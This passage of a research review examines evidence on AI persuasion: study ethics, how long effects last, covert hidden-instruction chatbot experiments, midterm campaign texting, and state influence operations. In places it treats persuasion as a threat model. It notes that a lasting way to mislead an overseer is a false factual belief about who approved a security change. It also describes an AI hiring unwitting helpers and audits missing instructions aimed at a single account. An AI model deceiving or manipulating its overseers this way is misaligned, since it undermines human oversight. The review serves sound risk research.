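Studies without prior consent are sometimes permissible. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists her conditions for them. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth the intrusion. Researchers should also tell people as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. If the study takes place in a community, researchers need permission from whoever looks after it. Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have failed the risk condition.

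Permission is the hardest condition to meet for a study like this one. The Zurich committee now intends to coordinate with online communities before experiments begin, and the r/changemyview moderators have said that they would refuse. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, they say that they gladly help researchers who approach them first but won't accept anyone manipulating members. A university team could still study old discussions there, but it could hardly repeat the experiment with the better controls needed to check the disputed numbers.

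Companies and covert campaigners face fewer obstacles. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research says industry is likely running many more unethical AI experiments with even less oversight. It adds that companies have used earlier scandals to justify restricting outside researchers. If so, much of the best evidence on covert persuasion will be private. The public will mostly learn about the campaigns that platforms catch, which are likely to be the clumsier ones.

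Researchers can recover some of the realism by getting consent for a study without revealing what the AI will argue for, as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) did with a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. Participants know researchers are observing them, but they don't know which of their opinions the AI is trying to change.

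## Checking how long the effects last and whether they add up

Researchers measured most of the shifts described so far within minutes of the conversation. An effect that lasted only minutes might be enough to get a password out of an engineer, but it wouldn't decide a vote months later unless the AI could persuade people again.

### What was left when researchers asked again

Few experiments include a follow-up survey. The 2025 British study by Hackenburg and colleagues had one, as did their 2026 comparison of AI with expert humans. Walter added one to an experiment in which a chatbot tried to moderate American views on aid to Ukraine. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) included one in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which tested an AI that argued against conspiracy theories participants believed. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) also included one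 in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, which used a chatbot to build support for transgender rights.

| Study | Persuader | Topic | Delay | Effect at first | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabtree and colleagues | GPT-4o | Transgender rights | 1 week | Intentions 0.23 SD, warmth 3.9 points, attitudes 0.09 SD | 19%, 43% and 99%, none distinguishable from zero |
| Walter | GPT-4o | Aid to Ukraine | 29 days | 0.39 points on a 7-point scale | Still statistically significant |
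| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | British policy | 1 month | About 9 to 10 points | 36% for the first chat, 42% for the second |
| Costello and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Conspiracy theories | 10 days and 2 months | 16.8 points | No measurable loss |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Donations | 4.5 months | 21.3% of a £1 bonus | No detectable effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Six AI models | British policy | Median 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points, about 14% |
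| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Humans | British policy | Median 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not detectable |

The ten-month survey has the longest delay of any follow-up on AI persuasion so far. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back, and 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments rated the same policies again. The AI's effect was small but still distinguishable from zero (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3 points), and its lead over the human persuaders had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The humans' remaining effect could plausibly have been as high as 1.9 points, a quarter of its original size, so the study doesn't show that human persuasion fades faster than AI persuasion. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up.

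A campaign that talked to voters ten months before an election would have lost most of its effect by election day, while one that waited until the last week would have lost much less. Timing matters even more for donations. The charity in the experiment kept what people first gave, but when those people received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

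Walter's follow-up best guards against participants answering out of politeness. It came from a different researcher account with a new layout and unrelated filler questions, so people had little reason to connect it with the chatbot. The main weakness is that, in the original comparison, Walter told the control chatbot to make participants feel validated and more confident in their existing opinion, so some of the gap between the groups may have come from the control chatbot strengthening those opinions.

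In the transgender-rights study, Crabtree and colleagues randomised 2,877 Americans to no conversation or to six exchanges with a chatbot that appealed to their moral values. A week later, no effect was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for dropout. Yet the effect on attitudes, such as support for laws against job discrimination, was almost exactly the same size as before (0.087 SD against 0.088). It lost significance because more than half the participants had left, which made the estimate much less precise, so the study can't settle whether people's opinions went back. The effect on intentions, such as plans to sign a petition, fell by four-fifths within the week, a drop that is probably too large to be chance.

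### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

The most durable result comes from the conspiracy experiments. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who rated it 50 or above then talked with the model, knowing it was an AI, for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the model was given their reasons and tried to rebut them, while in the control group it discussed a neutral topic.

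In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and 27% of treated participants ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Two months later, average belief was within a tenth of a point of its level just after the conversation (with a confidence interval of about 2.3 points either way). About 14% of participants didn't return, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points. Belief in other conspiracy theories, which nobody had discussed, also fell a little.

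These figures come from the original paper, which later needed a correction. Phelan, in a notice for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the researchers had applied screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The journal published an expression of concern, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, while the researchers said that a reanalysis supported their findings. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, updated in September 2026, gives corrected samples of 748 and 1,346 people. It still reports a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months, though the exact point figures may change.

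Later trials have mostly extended the immediate result to new conditions. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* describes an experiment with 955 people in which the effect didn't depend on participants knowing they were talking to a machine. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that the approach also works on theories that are still emerging. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested it on some of the oldest conspiracy theories. The Anti-Defamation League, which supported the study, calls the reduction durable.

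Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested what makes these conversations persuasive by changing one feature at a time. The effect held up when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It became much weaker only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

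### Why some effects last and others fade

The British chatbots also relied on facts, and more than half of their effect had gone after a month, so persuasion by facts doesn't always last. How long it lasts may depend more on the kind of question. Whether a government staged a moon landing is a factual question, and the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side. Someone who learns why a suspicious photograph looks the way it does has little reason to become suspicious again. Whether to build on the green belt depends on how much a person values cheaper housing compared with open countryside. A statistic about rents can seem decisive during a conversation, but the person can later forget it without their values having changed.

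No experiment has tested this explanation by randomly assigning people to factual or political questions and following both groups for the same length of time. The existing studies also differ in country, model, measurement and delay. If the explanation is right, the longest-lasting way to mislead an overseer may be to give them a false belief about a fact, such as who approved a change to a security system, rather than to change their general opinion of AI.

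A false belief might be easier to undo than a true one, because somebody can produce evidence against it. When Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for conspiracy theories, later corrections reversed the effect. This is encouraging for public claims, which other people can check, but less so for what an AI tells an official in private.

Opposing messages may also explain part of the fading in political studies. Participants went back to newspapers, friends and parties that gave them the other side or reminded them of what people like them usually think. None of the follow-ups isolates the effect of what participants heard in between. An effect that fades because of opposing messages could last much longer if the persuader also controls what the person reads, as in the scenario of the politician with a trusted assistant.

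There is less evidence on how the strength of prior views affects how long effects last. In the conspiracy experiments, people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview moved by only about 6 points, but that was the immediate effect. Crabtree and colleagues found signs that warmth towards transgender people lasted less well among conservatives, in an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons. Strongly held views may be harder to change but less likely to revert than weakly held ones.

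Dropout limits all of these comparisons. About 30% of Walter's participants didn't return, and a similar share dropped out of the ten-month survey. If people who enjoyed being persuaded are more likely to return, a follow-up will overstate how much of the effect lasted. Walter checked for this by recalculating the original effect using only the people who later returned, and got nearly the same result. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human, and that the AI still had an advantage at follow-up after they adjusted for dropout. The transgender-rights study lost so many people that its estimates remain very uncertain even after careful adjustments.

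### What repetition could do

An AI that people use every week doesn't need an effect that lasts ten months. Suppose that each conversation shifts a person's view by E points, that a share r of any shift is left by the time of the next conversation, and that effects simply add up. After many conversations, the total shift just after the latest one approaches:

total = E + E·r + E·r² + … = E / (1 − r)

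If one conversation a month has a 10-point effect and 40% of the total remains a month later, the total goes from 10 points to 14, then 15.6, and levels off near 17. At that stage, it falls to about 7 just before each new conversation. On these assumptions, repetition maintains an effect but doesn't increase it very much.

The ten-month result gives a very different answer. If the effect fell smoothly from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, the share retained each month was (1.9 / 12.9)^(1/10), or about 83%. With that share, the same formula levels off at about 57 points, though the uncertainty in the 1.9 figure alone means it could level off anywhere from 34 to 78 points.

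An effect that fades at a constant rate can't produce both results. If 40% of it remained after each month, practically nothing would be left after ten months. The studies used different models and participants, which may explain the conflict. Or most of an effect may fade within weeks while a small part hardly fades at all. Both results would fit if, for example, a seventh of each shift were permanent and the rest faded quickly enough to leave 40% of the whole shift after one month. Each conversation would then add about 1.4 points permanently.

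Simple addition must fail at some point because the scale ends at 100, so someone who starts at 60 can't move up by 57 points. If the 40% monthly rate also applied smoothly over shorter periods, daily conversations would add up to a shift of more than 300 points. It may be more realistic to assume that each conversation closes part of the remaining distance to the persuader's position. The next table shows the shift after twelve monthly conversations for someone who starts at 60. The first conversation moves them by 10 points in every case. In the last column, each conversation closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 100.

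| How each shift fades | Effects simply add up | Each conversation closes a quarter of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40% left each month | 17 points | 14 points |
| 83% left each month | 52 points (impossible from 60) | 26 points |
| A seventh permanent, the rest fading quickly | 29 points | 21 points |

The answers range from barely more than the effect of one conversation to more than the scale allows, and all the assumptions about fading come from the same two British results. To choose between these answers, researchers would have to measure how much a second, fifth or twentieth conversation on the same subject adds, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a subject for future research.

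Each conversation might add less than the last, partly because an AI will probably use its best arguments first. Across the British experiments, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. If the same pattern held across conversations, a second conversation with as many claims as the first would add only as much persuasion as doubling the number of claims in one conversation. People may also get bored, or notice that their assistant keeps returning to the same subject. But later conversations could instead add more than earlier ones if a history of good advice makes the AI's next argument more believable. Liu and colleagues saw trust in an AI fall with repeated use when it kept promoting wrong answers, so trust might rise with repeated use of an AI that was usually right.

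### Attachment and influence over repeated use

The longer studies of chatbots mostly measure how people feel about the chatbot rather than whether it has changed their minds. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third's had no information about them.

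In all three groups, participants felt closer to the AI with each session and rated it as more competent and useful. They also said they were more likely to take its advice, though this rating rose by only 0.08 points per session. Personal information made little difference to any of these trends. After the first session, both groups with a personalised AI were less inclined to follow its advice than the third group, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous, but the gap narrowed over the week.

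By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the AI for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In two of the three groups, participants had become less comfortable asking people over the five days. This is relevant to the worry about dependence, since someone who stops consulting friends has fewer chances to hear that an AI is wrong. But every group used an AI, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of five days of thinking and answering questions about relationships.

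A task on the last day came closer to measuring influence. The AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants thought part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. People with a personalised AI accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. Those whose AI remembered them may have accepted slightly more of the plausible ones. Participants did the task only once, so it can't show whether their reliance on the AI grew during the week.

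Akbulut and colleagues also summarise several related studies. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, chatbots that tried to build a relationship with their users affected how attached people became, and an AI with access to past chats seemed more like a friend than a tool. Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. This is a form of influence, but people who ask for advice are already looking for something to do. In another experiment, participants were less likely to take moral advice from an AI when it gave bad reasons.

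The attachment studies don't show that attachment gives an AI control over opinions, because their chatbots had no position to promote. A person can feel close to a chatbot and still ignore its views on immigration, as many people do with relatives. The scenarios in which a companion sways its user like an opinionated partner depend on closeness leading to influence. A proper test would give two groups the same assistant for months, have it favour a particular view in only one group, and randomly vary how often the subject came up. The researchers would then measure opinions again after a few weeks without the assistant. The eight-week stealth experiment comes closest to this design.

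## Checking how much persuasion reaches people in ordinary use and real campaigns

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to change its users' minds would probably be less obvious. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, people used a chatbot for their own purposes while it slipped hidden arguments into the conversations. This moved their opinions about a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive conversation did.

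### An assistant with a hidden opinion

The researchers invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email, and 4,423 enrolled. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice features, so that it could replace the one participants normally used. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. For four weeks, participants used it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, and their trust in it rose slightly. A computer then assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

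- The stealth group (1,422 people) got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.
- The control group (1,106 people) kept the unmodified chatbot.
- The open-conversation group (632 people) also kept the unmodified chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued directly against their view.

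In a hidden instruction, the researchers told the chatbot to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. They chose basic income because it is relevant to many everyday subjects and few Americans have firm views on it. Participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

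| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions | 0.034 SD (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The hidden effect barely passed the preregistered statistical test, and on the yes-or-no measure it could easily be zero. Seven surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and showed no clear sign of growth.

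### Adjusting for people who never got the message

The 0.034 figure is an intent-to-treat effect, the average for everyone assigned to the stealth chatbot, including the many people it never argued with. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested conversations about money on the home page. That nearly doubled the share, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Over the whole period, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

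For a company wondering whether such a scheme would work, the intent-to-treat effect is the right number, because it counts the people the scheme fails to reach. Estimating how well the argument works on people who do get it requires an adjustment:

effect on people reached = intent-to-treat effect / increase in share reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

Here 0.51 is the increase in the share of survey respondents who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The adjustment assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through those conversations, and that it didn't make anyone less likely to have one. Comparing people who heard the argument with people who didn't would be misleading, because people who ask a chatbot about jobs and taxes probably differ from those who don't.

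The adjustment doubles the effect, but the open conversation still had about five times the effect, so rare exposure explains only part of the gap. Length probably explains some of the rest. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. Timing matters too, since the survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while most of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the survey. Among them, the adjusted effect was 0.14 SD, although they may have differed from the other respondents in more than timing.

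Secrecy alone doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health, and paid participants to discuss social media with it. This chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 SD relative to one that gave both sides, so a hidden instruction can work reasonably well when users reliably bring up the subject.

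### Why more openings didn't bring more persuasion

People who often talk about money give a covert persuader more chances. Velez and colleagues estimated how many chances each participant would give by replaying their conversations from before the experiment with the hidden instruction switched on. During the experiment, the third of the stealth group with the most predicted chances averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. However, opinions in the top third moved no more than those in the bottom third.

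The researchers suggest that a passing remark is too weak to do much, however often it comes up, but their data can't rule out a slow build-up. The average participant had about 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved by 0.034 SD. If each conversation had added the same amount, the third of participants with the most exposure would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the third with the least, a difference too small for this study to detect. The result is good evidence against a steep build-up over eight weeks, but little evidence about the effect of an assistant that raises a subject a hundred times over two years.

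### What users noticed, and what a determined company could do

Participants noticed even these restrained hints. On five-point scales, the stealth group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the chatbot as much, so the commercial penalty appeared only in what they said they would do. Participants found the open chat far more obviously persuasive.

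Velez and colleagues conclude from this that a company would struggle to persuade users effectively without being detected if all it did was change a chatbot's instructions. They add that outside auditors could catch covert persuasion by repeatedly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political. Such an audit would work best on an instruction that applied to all users, and could easily miss one that applied only to a single minister's account.

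Several features of the study probably made persuasion easier than normal: the participants' weekly payments, the suggestions on the home page, and an issue on which people don't hold firm opinions. Persuasion was also harder in some ways, because the instruction was deliberately gentle, the researchers didn't train the models to persuade, and participants had used the service for only a month and knew the study might show them persuasive material. A determined company could also steer users towards slanted sources.

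The experiment also tested only remarks inserted into conversations about other topics. An assistant could instead slant its answers when users ask about politics, and its influence would then depend partly on how often they ask.

### How often people bring up politics with a chatbot

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

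Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrower definition of politics and found a lower share. In Anthropic's data from April and May, about half a percent of conversations were political, the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May.

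A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people. Suppose someone has 100 conversations with a chatbot over an autumn, and each has an independent 0.51% chance of being about elections. The chance that at least one is about elections is 1 − 0.9949¹⁰⁰, or about 40%. The real figure is probably lower because some people talk about politics much more than others. Velez and colleagues point out that the people who talk about it most also tend to have the firmest opinions.

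Low-profile contests are an important exception. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures, where many voters know little. Someone who asks which of two unfamiliar judges to choose is already paying attention, which campaigns struggle to get voters to do, and has no firm opinion to overcome. Whoever controls the chatbot's answer could therefore have much more influence than the eight-week experiment suggests, but only over contests that few people follow, and no study has measured that influence.

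Chatbots also use persuasive techniques without any hidden agenda. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday conversations with five models and found at least one such technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular Reddit comments on the same questions. Their definition is broad, since the most common technique was an appeal to logic, and they didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Still, exposure to arguments for a particular cause has to be counted separately, because users see persuasive language in nearly every reply but hardly ever see an argument about basic income.

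### Human campaigns have the same problem

Long before chatbots, laboratory studies reported much more attitude change than surveys of the public did. One reason, the psychologist Carl Hovland wrote in 1959, is that a laboratory audience is captive, while people at home mostly choose what they read and hear. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments, *The minimal persuasive effects of campaign contact in general elections*, found that campaign contact did very little to change whom people voted for.

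Given these findings, it is unsurprising that AI loses most of its measured persuasive effect outside the laboratory. A human canvasser who scores well in a paid text chat would have the same trouble getting strangers to talk, so the loss isn't evidence that AI is worse than humans at persuasion. AI might keep its lead over human persuaders in ordinary life, even though both have far smaller effects there.

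In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. A chatbot's messages cost almost nothing to produce, but a campaign still has to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, with this expense included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. At those prices, AI would let a campaign persuade between 1.3 and 2.1 times as many voters for the same money, which is useful but wouldn't let a small group outspend a national party.

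### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 US midterm elections were the first in which many campaigns could use conversational AI on voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a campaign loads a language model with approved material and tells it how to engage voters. The model can then hold thousands of text conversations a day, record what people care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI". According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a human usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

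Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them (about 0.9%) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but the group had no comparable set of voters who weren't texted, so her victory doesn't show that the texts worked.

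The companies that sell these tools report somewhat better figures. A partner at one of them, Vector Political, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The partner also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. Both statements could be true if the company texted each voter several times. CMOtech reports that two other vendors claim a 2% response rate to nearly 71,000 texts and a peak of 4.77% elsewhere.

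Campaign phone calls also reached few people two years earlier. The New York Times' *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) quotes a company that made AI campaign calls as saying that fewer than one person in ten picked up, whether the voice was AI or human. Most people who got one campaign's AI calls hung up within seconds.

### From 10,000 texts to a handful of votes

The number of votes that a texting campaign gains is roughly a product of four quantities:

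votes gained = people texted × share who reply × share of those who stay engaged × effect on those who stay

Tadepalli cites one midterm campaign in which 1.7% of voters replied to its chatbots and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, if the campaign texted 10,000 people, about 170 would reply and 17 to 34 would stay that long. If the chatbot persuaded 21% of them, which was the effect of the open conversation about basic income, the campaign would gain 4 to 7 votes.

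The 21-point effect is a high estimate for ordinary use and real campaigns, because it comes from paid participants who answered immediately after the persuasion attempt, on a subject few of them had thought about. The next table changes one quantity at a time.

| What changes | Share who reply | Share of those who stay | Effect (percentage points) | Votes per 10,000 people texted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
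| Starting case | 1.7% | 10% to 20% | 21 | 4 to 7 |
| Wisconsin's response rate | 0.9% | 10% to 20% | 21 | 2 to 4 |
| The highest response rate a vendor gave | 10% | 10% to 20% | 21 | 21 to 42 |
| Everyone who replies stays | 1.7% | 100% | 21 | 36 |
| Effect as small as in the US presidential experiment | 1.7% | 10% to 20% | 4 | About 1 |
| The AI persuades everyone who stays | 1.7% | 10% to 20% | 100 | 17 to 34 |

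The last row matters most for forecasts of superhuman persuasion. Even an AI that convinced everyone who had a long conversation with it would gain no more than 34 votes per 10,000 people, because so few would have that conversation. To do much better, it would have to get more people to reply. That also takes persuasive skill, but the survey experiments don't measure it.

Small gains can still decide a close election. A campaign that texted a million voters would gain about 360 to 710 votes in the starting case. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. But the calculation doesn't account for the effect of the other side's chatbots.

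Texting may be better at getting money from people who already agree. CMOtech reports that the vendors' 71,000 texts brought in 115 donations, or about 16 per 10,000 texts. There was no control group, so we don't know how many of those donors would have given anyway. But the figure fits the petition experiments, in which AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause.

### Covert influence operations

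Governments that run covert propaganda operations have strong motives and few scruples, so their results are another test of what AI persuasion can do. The main public evidence comes from AI companies that catch them. OpenAI rates these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and mostly measures how far an operation's content spreads. It doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

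OpenAI's first report covered five operations, from China, Iran, Israel and Russia, and none scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Tadepalli cites that report as evidence that such operations are "hilariously" ineffective. Several later operations fit that description. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that tried to stir up opposition to American data centres. OpenAI found no evidence that their message had spread meaningfully beyond the accounts' own activity. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an elaborate fake think tank that apparently reached only small audiences.

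The newest report, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), is harder to dismiss than earlier ones. It covers one Russian operation and one Iranian one. OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) gives further details. The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America and spread forged leaks, some of which drew fact-checks and official denials. The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. Its social media comments attracted little attention.

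AI did mostly clerical work in these operations. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, although they also had it draft some of the forgeries. OpenAI said that both operations closely resembled those from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. The fake institutions got the message in front of readers, and editors and local staff gave it credibility. The October report therefore weakens the claim that influence operations using AI always fail, but it adds little evidence that AI is good at changing minds.

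This case is more relevant to whether an AI could recruit helpers. The research centre's staff in Latin America apparently worked in good faith, not knowing that Russians controlled the centre through an invented person. An AI with money could hire people in the same way.

### When missing evidence counts

Tadepalli argues that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world, because if it did, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with visible results. The absence of such results is strong evidence for his conclusion only if we would probably have noticed them.

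Tadepalli compares the midterm results with the polls to judge whether AI-generated adverts changed many minds late in the campaign. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on these adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. If the adverts had had that effect, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

To see how much this proves, suppose that polling errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that any effect of the adverts came after the last polls. A four-point miss in the Democrats' favour would then be:

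- 37 times as likely if the adverts had no effect as if they had helped Republicans by 5 points
- 1.6 times as likely as if they had helped by 1 point
- 1.05 times as likely as if they had helped by a tenth of a point

So the polls are good evidence against an enormous effect but almost no evidence against a small one. Even that overstates what the test can show, because any persuasion that happened before the last polls would already have been reflected in them, and Republicans may have spent most where they were already in trouble. The adverts also provide little evidence about conversations with AI, since voters can't argue with a video, even one made with AI.

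The response rates are a better test because they measure exposure directly and the companies reporting them would like them to look high. If those companies report that about 1% or 2% of people reply, the true figure is unlikely to be much higher. The weak results of past influence operations fall somewhere in between as evidence. An operation that persuaded a large audience would probably attract investigators, but one that quietly misled a few officials might never be discovered. OpenAI rated the public posts from one such operation at the low end of category 2, but said it didn't have enough evidence to assess the covert attempts to trick individuals.

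Linch's October 2026 estimate, which places AI's persuasive ability between that of a median person and a median professional, also rests mainly on how little AI persuasion is visible in the world. Linch is moderately uncertain about the estimate and allows that real use, like experiments, may not bring out everything the latest models can do.

Low reach is fair evidence that AI is weak at persuasion if persuasion includes getting attention, as it does on Linch's definition. But real-world impact also depends on how many people try to use AI for persuasion, and in July one of the main texting companies was working with only about 50 campaigns. Slow adoption, company safeguards and campaigns' fear of embarrassment would all keep the impact low even if AI were highly persuasive. The estimate is therefore a reasonable summary of AI's influence on the public today, but a less reliable guide to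 what a capable AI could do if someone gave it more access and freedom than campaigns have.

Tadepalli's "no" is too strong for a similar reason. The participants in the eight-week experiment were ordinary chatbot users, and a direct conversation moved them by 21 points. The laboratory finding that such conversations persuade people held up, but it couldn't show how rarely people have them.

A campaign could measure how well persuasive chatbots work on real voters by waiting until people reply to its texts, then randomly giving half of them the persuasive chatbot and half a neutral one. Among people who reply, the expected effect in the starting case is about 3 percentage points, and roughly 4,000 people in each group would be enough to detect it if they all answered a later survey. The Wisconsin group, with more than 10,000 replies, had enough people to do this. If the campaign instead compared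 everyone it texts with everyone it doesn't, a standard test would need about 14 million voters in each group to detect an effect of 5 votes per 10,000 people.

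## Checking whether results on survey participants carry over to decision-makers

Hardly anyone replies to texting campaigns, which limits them, but an AI trying to persuade a particular minister or security engineer might not have that problem, because some people in such jobs already ask chatbots for help. However, nearly all the evidence on how well AI persuades comes from volunteers judging policies they have no power over. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI can change a decision made by a minister, a chief executive or the person overseeing an AI system. The nearest evidence comes from studies of legislators answering letters, judges reading risk scores, consultants checking an AI's work and university email users receiving simulated scam emails.

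### Why the public average may mislead

A housing minister has heard most of the arguments about building on the green belt, while many survey participants were hearing them for the first time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This difference is modest, but even the better-informed participants were members of the public. A minister also has advisers who can check a claim overnight and opponents who will look for mistakes, and could lose the job if the decision goes badly.

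Other differences make decision-makers easier to influence. For example, a persuader can come back to the same person many times, although someone who has refused ten times is probably harder to persuade than average.

Some decision-makers also start the conversation themselves. Peter Kyle, a former British technology secretary, used ChatGPT for policy advice, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). His successor, Liz Kendall, has not used chatbots for ministerial business. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he uses chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking. But his ministry told the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that he doesn't use them as minister, according to the group's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* Outsiders may therefore find it hard to learn how much AI advice a minister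 gets, let alone what effect it has.

### Letters to legislators

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran the best-known field experiment on politicians, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left- and right-leaning letters on six issues, and GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote new letters based on them. Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 American state legislators and compared how often each kind got a reply.

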